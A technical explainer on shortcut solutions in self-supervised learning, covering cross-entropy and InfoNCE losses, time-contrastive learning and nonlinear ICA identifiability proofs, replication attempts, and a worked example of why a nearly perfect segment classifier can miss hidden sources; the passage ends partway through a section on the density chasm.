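# Shortcut Solutions in Self-Supervised Learning: When the Auxiliary Classification Task Is Too Easy

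## What is an auxiliary classification task, and what counts as a shortcut?

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on data without hand-made labels. The designer invents a task whose correct answers can be taken from the data itself, and trains a network to solve it. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen, 2023) describes this as turning an unsupervised problem, such as learning features, into a supervised one, such as classification. The invented task is called an auxiliary task, though many papers call it a "pretext task" or "surrogate task". Its answers usually have no value in themselves. The designer wants the internal description of the data that the network forms while learning to produce them. In the standard pipeline described in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), the designer then uses whatever labels exist to train a small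 prediction model on top of that description, or to adjust the whole network further.

A brain-recording experiment in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) illustrates the parts of an auxiliary classification task. The data came from nine healthy volunteers, each recorded at rest in two ten-minute sessions using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's activity through 306 sensor channels in a helmet. Hyvärinen and Morioka divided each session into 48 segments of 12.5 seconds and labeled every data point (the readings at one instant) with its segment number. They then trained a network to predict that number from the data point alone. The network's last hidden layer had ten units and fed a simple linear classifier. After training, they discarded the classifier and kept the ten numbers from the hidden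 layer. They call the method time-contrastive learning (TCL).

Labeling the segments of a brain recording is useful only as a way to train the network. Brain activity drifts, and one group of regions may be more active in the third minute than in the seventh, so a network that can tell the segments apart should have learned what changes.

After training, the designer keeps only the encoder, a function $f$ that maps an observation $x$ to its representation $f(x)$. The method assumes that unobserved quantities $z$, called latent variables or sources, generate each observation through a fixed function, $x = g(z)$, and that no two values of $z$ produce the same $x$. In the MEG case, the latent variables would be the activities of separate brain networks, and every sensor would record a mixture of them. The designer wants $f$ to undo the mixing, at least for the latent variables that matter to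 the project, which are called the intended latent variables. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that TCL does this under certain conditions, up to some known transformations.

Researchers cannot observe $z$ directly in real data, so they train a small model, called a probe, on the frozen representation to test whether it can predict a given variable. Hyvärinen and Morioka had further sessions in which the volunteers saw, heard or felt stimuli. They averaged the encoder's output over each block of time and gave these averages to a linear classifier to predict the kind of stimulus, or its absence. Chance accuracy was 25 per cent, and the classifier was consistently more accurate with TCL features than with those of the rival methods.

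### Cross-entropy and InfoNCE

Training needs a number to minimise, and for classification that number is nearly always the cross-entropy. Take $n$ data points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, let $k_i$ be the segment that point $i$ came from, and let $K$ be the number of segments. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(k_i\mid x_i),\qquad p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_k^\top f(x)+b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(w_j^\top f(x)+b_j)}.$$

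The network learns the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ along with $f$, and uses them to convert the representation into a score for segment $k$. The exponentials and the division turn the $K$ scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct segment. It is $\log 48$, about 3.87, if the network spreads its probability evenly over 48 segments, and zero if the network always gives the correct segment a probability of one.

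Contrastive methods do without a fixed list of classes and work with pairs. A positive pair consists of two observations that the method treats as matching, such as two crops of one photograph. A negative pair joins an observation to one drawn from elsewhere in the data. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the loss that most of this work now uses, InfoNCE. Given an observation $x$, the network must pick its true match $x^+$ out of a line-up that also contains $m$ negatives $x_1^-,\dots,x_m^-$. In the form that Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, use,

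$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp(f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau)}{\exp(f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp(f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau)}\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of the pair and the negatives. The encoder's outputs here all have length one, so the product $f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ measures how closely the directions of two representations match, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite. The temperature $\tau$ is positive, and a small $\tau$ gives more weight to the pairs with the most similar representations.

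The two fractions have the same form, except that a candidate answer's score comes from a learned weight vector in the first and from the encoded candidate itself in the second. The "class" in InfoNCE is the position of the true match among the candidates, so there are $m+1$ classes, and guessing gives a loss of $\log(m+1)$. Van den Oord and colleagues explicitly describe their loss as the categorical cross-entropy of classifying the positive sample correctly. Noise-contrastive estimation, an older related method, uses binary classification on one sample at a time, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains, whereas InfoNCE identifies the positive sample within a set.

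Van den Oord and colleagues also show that the exponentiated score of a perfect classifier is proportional to the density ratio $p(x^+\mid x)/p(x^+)$. Here $p(x^+\mid x)$ is the probability density of a candidate given that it is the partner of $x$, and $p(x^+)$ is its density as a random draw. Chehab and colleagues give the matching result for the yes-or-no case. So a feature on which true partners agree more often than random draws do will affect the ratio, whether or not anyone wanted that feature represented.

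### Solving the task without the intended variables

A shortcut feature solves the auxiliary task, wholly or in large part, without the intended latent variables. Hyvärinen and Morioka report that a single classifier for all segments of all sessions tends to learn mainly the measurement artefacts that differ between volunteers and sessions. Nine volunteers with two sessions each give 18 sessions and 864 segments, so guessing has a loss of $\log 864$, about 6.76. A feature that reveals only the session narrows the choice to 48 segments and brings the loss down to 3.87, even if the encoder represents nothing about changing brain activity. To remove this shortcut, Hyvärinen and Morioka gave every session its own classifier on top of one shared encoder, so that recognising the session no longer lowered the loss.

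In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) deliberately added a shortcut to an auxiliary task. They rotated pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the angle. The rationale is that one has to recognise a horse to know which way up it goes. They then added a tiny arrow near the corner of each picture that indicated the angle. With the arrow, a probe on the resulting representation identified the category of 17.8 per cent of test pictures, compared with 81.8 per cent without the arrow and 10 per cent for guessing. Only the arrow changed, so the drop can be attributed to it, though the shortcut was artificial.

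Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to predict where one image patch lay relative to another, and already warned of "trivial" shortcuts such as a texture that continues from patch to patch. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a more general account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, drawing mostly on supervised learning, where people supply the labels. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, and they collect failures that researchers had previously treated as separate problems. One classifier recognised cows well as long as they stood on grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from the hospitals it had trained on but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the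 hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts partly to the loss function, because with cross-entropy, learning tends to stop once the network has found a simple predictor.

Theory has begun to support this in very small models. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network whose true target is the exclusive-or of two inputs, but where a simpler linear feature spuriously correlates with the answer. When that correlation is at its maximum, the linear feature comes to dominate and suppresses the true one. Feature suppression is the loss of one predictive feature because another already reduces the training loss. Robinson and colleagues study it in contrastive learning as well.

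### Overfitting and collapse are different failures

An overfitted network has learned peculiarities of its training examples, so its accuracy drops on new examples from the same source. A network that relies on a shortcut stays accurate on such examples. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. A plain three-layer network did well on new images made the same way but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) would all have worked as rules, and testing on images made the same way cannot show which one a network has learned. The same problem arises in auxiliary tasks. An artefact that marks a whole MEG session is present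 in both the training and the held-out data, so good held-out accuracy rules out overfitting but not a shortcut.

Collapse means that the encoder gives the same output for every input. Doersch and colleagues saw it in early training runs, where the network came to predict equal probabilities for all eight patch positions and the activations in two of its layers fell to zero. They fixed it with batch normalisation, which forces activations to vary across examples. Collapse is easy to notice under either of the two losses above. If $f$ is constant, every InfoNCE score is equal, the fraction is $1/(m+1)$, and the loss stays at chance level. (A loss that only pulled positive pairs together would not reveal collapse, since a constant encoder minimises it.) With a shortcut, the training loss is low and the representation varies across inputs, but it varies with features other than those the task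 was meant to teach.

### When the label is only a means

In the pneumonia case, the label was what the designers wanted. The fault was in their test, which used scans from hospitals seen in training, and scans from new hospitals exposed the problem. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines this supervised notion of a shortcut. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning is defined as relying on the spurious part.

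That definition assumes that the label still matters in deployment, but nobody needs an auxiliary label, such as the segment number or the rotation angle, once the encoder is trained. Suppose that every image the encoder ever receives contains Minderer's arrow. The network would still predict the angle correctly on new images and unfamiliar kinds of object, so the arrow would not count as a shortcut under the formal definition, even though the representation would be nearly useless for recognising objects. Removing the arrows would reveal the dependence, but only someone who already suspected them would think to try it.

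Perfect held-out accuracy on an auxiliary task therefore shows that the representation contains enough information to solve that task. It doesn't show that the representation includes the intended latent variables, because the data may have offered an easier solution. *Representation learning from OCT images* (2026), a review of work on a type of eye scan, cautions that auxiliary objectives that don't match the clinical goal may produce representations that miss signs of disease. *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (2025) calls the auxiliary task the primary source of shortcut bias in self-supervised learning. This seems too strong, because shortcuts depend on the dataset as well as the task. Networks trained on human labels also take shortcuts, and in Minderer's experiment the rotation task was harmless until the data contained an arrow.

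Whether a feature counts as a shortcut also depends on the encoder's purpose, though Minderer and colleagues would disagree. They define shortcuts purely by the auxiliary task, as easily learned features that predict its label and allow the network to stop learning once it has found them. Their reason is that the designer of a general-purpose encoder cannot know what people will later use it for, and any supposed shortcut could be needed for some use. For example, a watermark that reveals a photograph's rotation is what a watermark detector looks for. Their definition can be applied without knowing the use, but it also covers features worth having, such as a dog's eyes, which help to solve the rotation task quickly and also help to recognise dogs. A definition that refers to the intended variables does not count such features as shortcuts, but it requires the designer to say what was intended.

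What counts as nuisance, the variation in the data that the designer does not want represented, also depends on what the encoder is for. An MEG researcher studying brain networks wants the encoder to ignore differences between recording sessions, but a technician checking whether the sensors have shifted between sessions needs almost only those differences. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in contrastive learning generally, a later task may need the variation that the objective treats as nuisance.

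Van den Oord and colleagues trained a speech encoder with InfoNCE on 100 hours of read English, where the true match was a moment up to 120 milliseconds ahead in the same recording. A linear probe on the representation identified the speaker, out of 251, with 97.4 per cent accuracy, and the phone (the speech sound being uttered), out of 41, with 64.6 per cent. Some of this gap is due to the linear probe, since a probe with a hidden layer reached 72.5 per cent on phones. The choice of negatives also affected the linear probe's phone accuracy, which was 57.3 per cent when the negatives came only from other recordings by a mixture of speakers and 64.6 per cent when they came only from other recordings by the same speaker. This is probably because, with mixed speakers, the encoder can pick out the true match by voice alone most of the time. The voice is therefore a shortcut if the representation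 is meant for transcription, but not if it is meant for recognising speakers.

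## When does classifying time segments recover the hidden sources?

Time-contrastive learning is unusual in being supported by a theorem. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved that the last hidden layer of a perfect segment classifier contains the sources, up to known transformations, if the data follow a particular nonlinear independent component analysis model.

### Why independence alone is not enough

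Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent signals using only recordings that mix them. Levinsson and Wang (2025), in *Generalizability for Representation Learning on Downstream Tasks*, give the classic example of a party where several people talk at once and several microphones each pick up a blend of the voices. The goal is to recover each voice without knowing how the room mixed them. If every microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, linear ICA can do this as long as the voices don't have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, though it returns them in an arbitrary order and at arbitrary volumes.

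Nonlinear ICA drops the restriction to weighted sums. An observation is $x=g(z)$, where the sources $z_1,\dots,z_d$ are independent and $g$ can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse. Because $g$ is so flexible, independence is no longer enough to identify the true sources. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, recall Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 result that for any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, one can build a function of both that is independent of $x_1$. One such function is the percentile of $x_2$ among the values that occur with a given $x_1$, which is spread evenly between 0 and 100 for every value of $x_1$. So $x_1$ and this percentile meet the independence requirement for sources, even though $x_1$ is just the raw signal from one microphone.

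Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, illustrate the problem with a rotation. Suppose two sources are Gaussian with equal spread, so that a plot of one against the other is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud changes the values of both sources but not their distribution, and a different mixing function can undo the rotation before it mixes. The observations are then the same, so no amount of data can distinguish the original sources from the rotated ones. A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines the latent variables up to stated transformations, such as a change of order. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that no model of this kind is identifiable if the latent variables have one fixed distribution, whatever its shape.

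A distribution that changes over time avoids this problem. Suppose the cloud is round in one stretch of the recording and twice as long as it is wide in the next, while the mixing stays the same. Rotating by 30 degrees still leaves the round cloud unchanged, but it tilts the long one, which makes its two coordinates correlated. The rotated sources are therefore not independent in the second stretch and can be ruled out.

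### The source model and the procedure

Hyvärinen and Morioka assume that the recording divides into $K$ segments and that each source has a constant distribution within a segment. In the simplest version, the log density of source $i$ in segment $k$ is

$$\log p_k(z_i)=\lambda_{ik}\,q(z_i)-\log Z(\lambda_{ik}).$$

The function $q$ is the same for every source and segment, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the number $\lambda_{ik}$ changes from segment to segment. With $q(z)=-z^2/2$, the source is Gaussian with variance $1/\lambda_{ik}$. With $q(z)=-|z|$, the source is Laplacian, with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and its spread is proportional to $1/\lambda_{ik}$. In both cases, a smaller $\lambda_{ik}$ means the source varies more.

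As before, the designer trains an encoder $f$ with a linear classifier on top (multinomial logistic regression) to predict the segment labels. The encoder has $d$ outputs, one for each source. After training, the designer discards the classifier and applies linear ICA to the encoder's outputs to recover the sources.

### From the classifier to the sources

The proof compares two expressions for the same density ratio, one from the classifier and one from the source model. For the classifier, adding the same amount to every segment's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Hyvärinen and Morioka set $w_1$ and $b_1$ to zero. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier outputs the true probability of each segment given $x$. Bayes' rule expresses that probability through $p_k(x)$, the density of $x$ in segment $k$. Dividing the probability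 of segment $k$ by that of segment 1 and taking logarithms gives, for segments of equal length,

$$w_k^\top f(x)+b_k=\log p_k(x)-\log p_1(x).$$

Unequal lengths only add a constant.

The source model gives the densities on the right-hand side. The sources are independent, so their log densities add up, and the change from $z$ to $x$ contributes a term for how much the inverse of $g$ stretches or shrinks space around $x$:

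$$\log p_k(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_{ik}\,q(z_i)+\log\lvert\det J(x)\rvert-\log Z_k.$$

$J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the inverse of $g$, and $Z_k$ is the product of the sources' normalising constants in segment $k$. The Jacobian term can be very complicated, and its gradient is a major obstacle for methods that fit the whole density by maximum likelihood. Here it cancels. The mixing is the same in every segment, so the term is also the same, and subtracting the expression for segment 1 removes it:

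$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\lambda_{ik}-\lambda_{i1})\,q(z_i)=w_k^\top f(x)+\beta_k,$$

where $\beta_k$ collects everything that doesn't depend on $x$. There is one such equation per segment. Stacked together, they read

$$L\,q(z)=W f(x)+\beta.$$

$L$ is a table with $K$ rows and $d$ columns whose entries are the differences $\lambda_{ik}-\lambda_{i1}$, the rows of $W$ are the classifier's weight vectors, and $q(z)$ is the list $q(z_1),\dots,q(z_d)$. If no column of $L$ is a weighted sum of the other columns, $L$ has full column rank, and a matrix $L^{+}$ exists with $L^{+}L=I$. Multiplying by it solves for the sources:

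$$q(z)=L^{+}W f(x)+L^{+}\beta.$$

So every $q(z_i)$ is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs plus a constant. The designer does not need to know $L$ or $\lambda$. The square matrix $L^{+}W$ must also be invertible. Otherwise, some $q(z_i)$ would be a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, which is impossible for functions of separate, independent variables.

The encoder's outputs are still a linear mixture of the $q(z_i)$. Linear ICA can separate them because $q$ has an upper bound, so the $q(z_i)$ cannot be Gaussian. The final output gives each source's distance from zero but not its sign, because $q$ is typically a square or an absolute value. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the sign is recoverable in principle when $q$ rises or falls steadily with $|z|$, because the points where $q(z_i)$ reaches its maximum divide the space of observations into two halves, one for each sign. They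 concede that this may be very difficult in practice.

In *Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA*, Monti, Zhang and Hyvärinen (2019) found a weakness in the linear ICA step: it needs the sources to be independent over the whole recording, but they are independent within each segment. If two speakers tend to be loud in the same segments, the sizes of their signals are correlated overall. With many segments and randomly drawn $\lambda$, the problem goes away. For cases with few segments, Monti and colleagues designed a linear ICA method that models the segments explicitly. In their simulations, it outperformed two standard algorithms and an older method for signals with changing variance.

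### What the assumptions require

The proof assumes an optimal classifier, meaning one whose probabilities are exactly right at every $x$. High accuracy is a much weaker property, because a classifier can rank the correct segment first every time and still badly misestimate the density ratios from which the sources are recovered. Exact probabilities require a network that can approximate any function, training that finds the global minimum, and infinite data. Real projects have none of these, and Khemakhem and colleagues constructed data on which TCL classified the segments accurately but failed to recover the sources.

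The theorem also assumes that the mixing is invertible, free of noise and identical in all segments, with as many sources as recorded channels. If a sensor shifts halfway through the recording, the Jacobian no longer cancels, and the classifier can use the shift to tell the segments apart.

With $K$ segments, the rank of $L$ is at most $K-1$, because its first row compares segment 1 with itself and so contains only zeros. Recovering $d$ sources therefore requires at least $d+1$ segments. Monti and colleagues accordingly require three experimental conditions for two variables.

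Having enough segments doesn't help if the sources change in step. Take two Gaussian sources and three segments, with $\lambda$ equal to 1, 2 and 3 for the first source and 1, 3 and 5 for the second. Then

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both sources change in every segment, but the second column is twice the first, so every equation contains the same combination, $q(z_1)+2q(z_2)$, and its two parts can't be separated. If the last value is 4 instead of 5, the bottom row becomes $(2,3)$ and both parts can be recovered. Hyvärinen and Morioka rule out the first case by requiring that the sources be modulated "sufficiently independently". Khemakhem and colleagues show that this condition holds with probability one if the $\lambda$ values are drawn randomly and independently. Their result is reassuring for simulations but less so for real recordings, where a common cause such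 as drowsiness could change many brain signals together.

### When the segments are too similar

If the sources have the same distribution in every segment, $L$ contains only zeros. All density ratios then equal one, and the best classifier gives each segment a probability of $1/K$. It can do this with $W=0$ and any encoder, even an untrained one, so the encoder need not contain any information about the sources.

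The same thing can happen to a single source. If its distribution never changes, its column in $L$ is all zeros and it drops out of every equation. Hyvärinen and Morioka use this to reduce dimension. If only $m$ of the $d$ sources change, an encoder with $m$ outputs recovers those and discards the rest. This is useful if the discarded sources are background noise. But if one of them is the variable the designer wanted, training on segment labels does not push the encoder to represent it, however well the training goes.

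Full column rank either holds or fails, and with infinite data even a tiny change in $\lambda$ is enough to satisfy it. With finite data, the size of the change matters. Suppose that source 2 differs between two segments by only 0.01 in $\lambda$ while the other sources stay constant. Then $0.01\,q(z_2)$ equals the log density ratio plus a constant, so an error of 0.05 in the learned log ratio becomes an error of 5 in $q(z_2)$. More generally, errors can grow by up to one over the smallest factor by which $L$ stretches any vector. The formulas set no upper limit on the differences between segments, and in theory larger differences only help.

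### The simulation and an attempt to repeat it

Hyvärinen and Morioka tested the theorem on artificial data whose sources they knew. They generated 20 Laplacian sources in segments of 512 points, with each $\lambda$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and mixed them with a random neural network. A one-layer network made the mixing linear, and more layers made it more nonlinear. The encoder always had as many layers as the mixing network. After training, they applied linear ICA and measured the average correlation between the true $q(z_i)$ and the recovered values.

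The classifier did better than chance, defined as the accuracy obtained with a randomly initialised encoder. Both accuracy and source correlation fell as the mixing network got deeper. With more segments, however, accuracy fell while source correlation rose. Accuracy fell because, among many segments, some inevitably have very similar distributions and are hard to tell apart, but each new segment also adds an equation to $L\,q(z)=Wf(x)+\beta$. Comparing accuracy across tasks with different numbers of segments is therefore a poor way to judge which encoder is better.

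It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the number of segments rather than the amount of data. Each segment had 512 points, so the data grew from 4,096 points with 8 segments to 131,072 with 256. Hyvärinen and Morioka describe the result as an effect of the amount of data.

The three rival methods all failed when the mixing was nonlinear, although a linear ICA method based on changing variance did very well on linear mixtures. The test of TCL relied on four choices that someone with a real recording would have to guess. The encoder had the right number of outputs and the same depth as the mixing network, the segment boundaries were the true ones, and the output units computed absolute values, which is the form of $q$ for Laplacian sources.

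Levinsson and Wang repeated the simulation for a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, using mixing networks of one to five layers and 8 to 512 segments. Unlike Hyvärinen and Morioka, they divided the data into training, validation and test sets. They only partly confirmed the original result, because source correlation fell at high segment counts. In a variant where the encoder always had three layers, correlation peaked at 64 segments.

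They attribute the discrepancy mainly to the original experiment's lack of a data split, which would have let overfitting inflate the correlations. That is plausible, but they also used a different optimiser and a different measure of dependence, and any of these changes could have contributed. They explain the decline itself by arguing that telling very many segments apart becomes too hard. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it assumes an optimal classifier. It also gives no guarantee for their runs with 8 and 16 segments, which are too few for 20 sources.

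Levinsson and Wang also tested how well linear regression on the learned features could predict weighted sums of the sources. For the sum that was hardest to predict, the share of variance explained fell almost to zero as the number of segments increased, which they interpret as the model collapsing towards the mean. The low score may instead come from the test itself. They restate the theorem as recovering $z$ up to a linear transformation, but the original recovers $q(z)$, which here is $-|z|$. A Laplacian source centred on zero is uncorrelated with its absolute value, so even perfect features would explain none of the variance in this test. Their measure of source correlation avoids this problem because it can detect nonlinear dependence, so its decline is stronger evidence against simply adding segments.

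They also mixed recordings of piano, violin, drums and guitar, artificially varying the volume of each instrument from segment to segment. They compared four segments with eight for five combinations of instruments, each with linear and nonlinear mixing. Going from four segments to eight lowered accuracy in all ten comparisons, but source correlation rose in five and fell in five. For all four instruments mixed nonlinearly, accuracy dropped from 77 to 42 per cent while the correlation went from 0.71 to 0.72. These experiments are small, and four segments are too few for four sources, but the results, like those of the simulations, suggest that accuracy is a poor measure of how well the sources are recovered.

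### Other auxiliary variables

The Jacobian cancels even when the labels are not segments of time. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner generalised the argument to any observed auxiliary variable $u$, as long as the sources are independent of one another given $u$. This variable could be the time itself, the previous data point, a class label, the position of a patch in an image, or the sound that accompanies a picture.

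The auxiliary task is now to tell real pairs $(x,u)$ from pairs in which $u$ has been shuffled. These are positive and negative pairs, and the best classifier's score is again a log density ratio, $\log p(x\mid u)-\log p(x)$. The network has to compute the score as a sum with one term per encoder output,

$$r(x,u)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\psi_i\big(f_i(x),u\big),$$

where the functions $\psi_i$ are also learned. This form matters because each source contributes a separate term to the log density, and the proof consists in showing that the two sums can match for every $u$ only if each $f_i$ depends on a single source.

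Under these conditions, each encoder output is an invertible function of one source. This result is stronger than the one for TCL because no linear mixture remains and the sign is not lost. But it requires the encoder to be invertible and $u$ to affect the sources in a more varied way. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the second requirement the assumption of variability. It concerns the first and second derivatives of each source's log density and needs at least $2d+1$ values of $u$, or 41 for 20 sources.

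The source model of TCL cannot meet this requirement because $u$ changes only one number per source, $\lambda_{ik}$. This gives $d$ sources at most $d$ independent directions of change, but the proof needs $2d$. For such simple sources, Hyvärinen and colleagues prove a separate theorem with essentially the same result as TCL. It shows that $d+1$ suitable values of $u$ are enough to recover the $q(z_i)$, but only up to a linear mixture. In simulations with five sources and 65,536 data points, their method did about as well as TCL, even though they did not force the encoder to be invertible.

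The generalisation usually does not apply when the auxiliary variable $u$ is computed from the observation $x$, because knowing $u$ then typically makes the sources dependent. For example, if $u$ is the sum of two sources, anyone who knows $u$ and one source also knows the other. Many auxiliary tasks in self-supervised learning take their labels from the observation, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them unless conditional independence can be shown to hold.

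### Fitting the whole density instead of a ratio

Hyvärinen and colleagues noted that nobody had shown whether the leftover linear mixture came from the source model or only from the TCL algorithm. Khemakhem and colleagues answered this question with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which pairs an encoder with a decoder that reconstructs the data from the representation. Training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the data. In a standard VAE, the latent variables have one fixed distribution, which makes the model unidentifiable. In their version, the identifiable VAE, this distribution depends on $u$.

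Their rank condition is the same as the one for $L$, but the model allows noise in the observations and fewer sources than channels. If $q$ is not monotonic, as with squares and absolute values, the data determine each $q(z_i)$ up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one. But if the sources are Gaussian and only their means change, no method can fully remove the linear mixture. The sources then form the same round cloud in every segment, centred at a different point, and rotating all the clouds and their centres together leaves the sources independent in each segment.

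In a test with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 points, the identifiable VAE reached an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources. Three autoencoders whose latent distribution did not depend on $u$ all failed. With 10 to 50 segments, the identifiable VAE did slightly better than TCL. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that the theory also covered discrete observations, such as counts, but later withdrew the claim because of an error in the proof.

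### Recovering the dynamics as well

The theorems so far use differences in distribution between values of $u$. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification*, use the way a system moves from one moment to the next. They assume that

$$z_{t+1}=h(z_t)+\varepsilon_t,\qquad x_t=g(z_t),$$

where $h$ is an unknown invertible rule of motion and $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise. Recovering both the hidden state and the rule from observations is called system identification.

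González Laiz and colleagues train with InfoNCE. The true match for $x_t$ is the next observation, $x_{t+1}$, and the negatives come from random moments. A learned function $\hat h$ predicts the next representation from that of $x_t$, and the score is the negative squared distance between this prediction and the candidate's representation. They prove that at the global minimum, for an infinitely long series, $f(x_t)=Az_t+b$ for some invertible matrix $A$, and that $\hat h$ is the true rule expressed in the same coordinates. The encoder thus recovers $z$, with its signs, up to a linear transformation and a shift. The sources don't have to be independent, and their distribution doesn't have to change over time. The proof needs a correction term in the score, but leaving it out made no difference on the time series they tested.

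The guarantee requires the function $\hat h$. Without it, the loss rewards an encoder for giving consecutive observations similar representations, even though the true state has moved. González Laiz and colleagues prove that this plain version cannot identify even linear dynamics. They also compared it with a version that uses a linear $\hat h$, on a million steps of a three-dimensional state that rotated by 5 degrees around each axis per step and was observed through a nonlinear mixture with 50 channels. The plain version explained 73.6 per cent of the variance in the true state on average, with large differences between runs, and the version with $\hat h$ explained 99.0 per cent.

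The plain version did much better when the state moved little per step compared with the noise. It then explained 99.7 per cent on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. Leaving out $\hat h$ amounts to assuming that the state changes only through noise, which is nearly true for small steps.

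## Why can a nearly perfect classifier miss the sources?

When a recording's segments are very easy to tell apart, the trained encoder can represent one source well and the others hardly at all, even though larger differences between segments only help in the TCL theorem.

The two statements are compatible because the theorem assumes an optimal classifier. For any fixed separation, more data and training bring a flexible network closer to that classifier. In a real project, however, data and training time are fixed. If the separation grows while they stay the same, a classifier that uses only the easiest source has almost the same loss as one that uses every source, so training does very little to make the network use the others.

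Four faults can leave a classifier with high accuracy but a poor representation, and each needs a different fix. There may be too few data points where the segments overlap, which is where the missing sources affect the classification. The gradients may shrink once the classifier is confident. The encoder may have too few outputs to hold all the sources. Or the segments may not overlap at all, in which case the density ratio is infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

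### Three segments and two sources

The following example is the author's own calculation. Two Gaussian sources have variance one throughout, and only their means change. In the three segments, the means are

$$(0,0),\qquad (s,1),\qquad (2s,0).$$

Source 1 rises by $s$ standard deviations at each boundary. Source 2 rises by one standard deviation in the middle segment and then returns to zero. The more general form of Hyvärinen and Morioka's source model, in which each source has a fixed baseline density, covers this case. The table of differences is

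$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\ s&1\\ 2s&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2 for every $s$ above zero. With an optimal classifier, both sources are therefore weighted sums of the encoder's outputs, plus constants. (Finding the right weights is a separate problem, as with all Gaussian sources that change only in their means.) If $r_k$ is the log density ratio of segment $k$ to segment 1, then $r_2=s z_1+z_2$ and $r_3=2s z_1$, apart from constants, so

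$$z_2=r_2-\tfrac12 r_3+\text{constant}.$$

This works as well at $s=8$ as at $s=1$, but source 2 contributes much less to the classification at $s=8$. For equal numbers of points from two neighbouring segments, the best classifier that uses source 1 alone has error probability $Q(s/2)$, where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. With both sources, the distance between the means is $\sqrt{s^2+1}$, and the error probability falls to $Q(\sqrt{s^2+1}/2)$.

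| Separation $s$ | Errors per 10,000 points, source 1 alone | Errors that source 2 prevents | Reduction in cross-entropy from source 2 (nats per point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,085 | 688 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 1,587 | 269 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 228 | 31 | 0.0080 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 0.00049 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.000012 |

Only source 1 changes from row to row, but this shrinks the improvement in cross-entropy from representing source 2 by a factor of nearly 8,000. At $s=8$, a classifier that ignores source 2 is already more than 99.99 per cent accurate, and using source 2 would be expected to prevent only about one error per quarter of a million points.

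Nonlinear mixing does not change these figures. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) proves that an invertible map leaves the density ratio unchanged at corresponding points, because the Jacobian cancels, as it does in the TCL proof. Two segments therefore overlap exactly as much in the sensor readings as in the sources.

The calculation shows only that an encoder barely needs source 2 to achieve a low loss. The encoder might still carry source 2, for instance because the untrained network already passed it through. A probe could then find it, but its presence would not be a result of training.

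### The density chasm

In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) named the sampling problem the "density chasm". The term describes a gap between two distributions so large that a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate with a poor estimate of the density ratio. Such a failure could come from a model of the wrong form, an optimiser that misses the minimum, or too few samples. Rhodes and colleagues designed an experiment in which only the shortage of samples could be the cause.

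They drew 10,000 samples from each of two Gaussians, a broad one with standard deviation 1 and a peaked one with standard deviation 0.000001. Their classifier had the correct quadratic form and only one free parameter, so they could find the minimum of the loss by trying values on a grid. The minimum was far from the parameter's true value.

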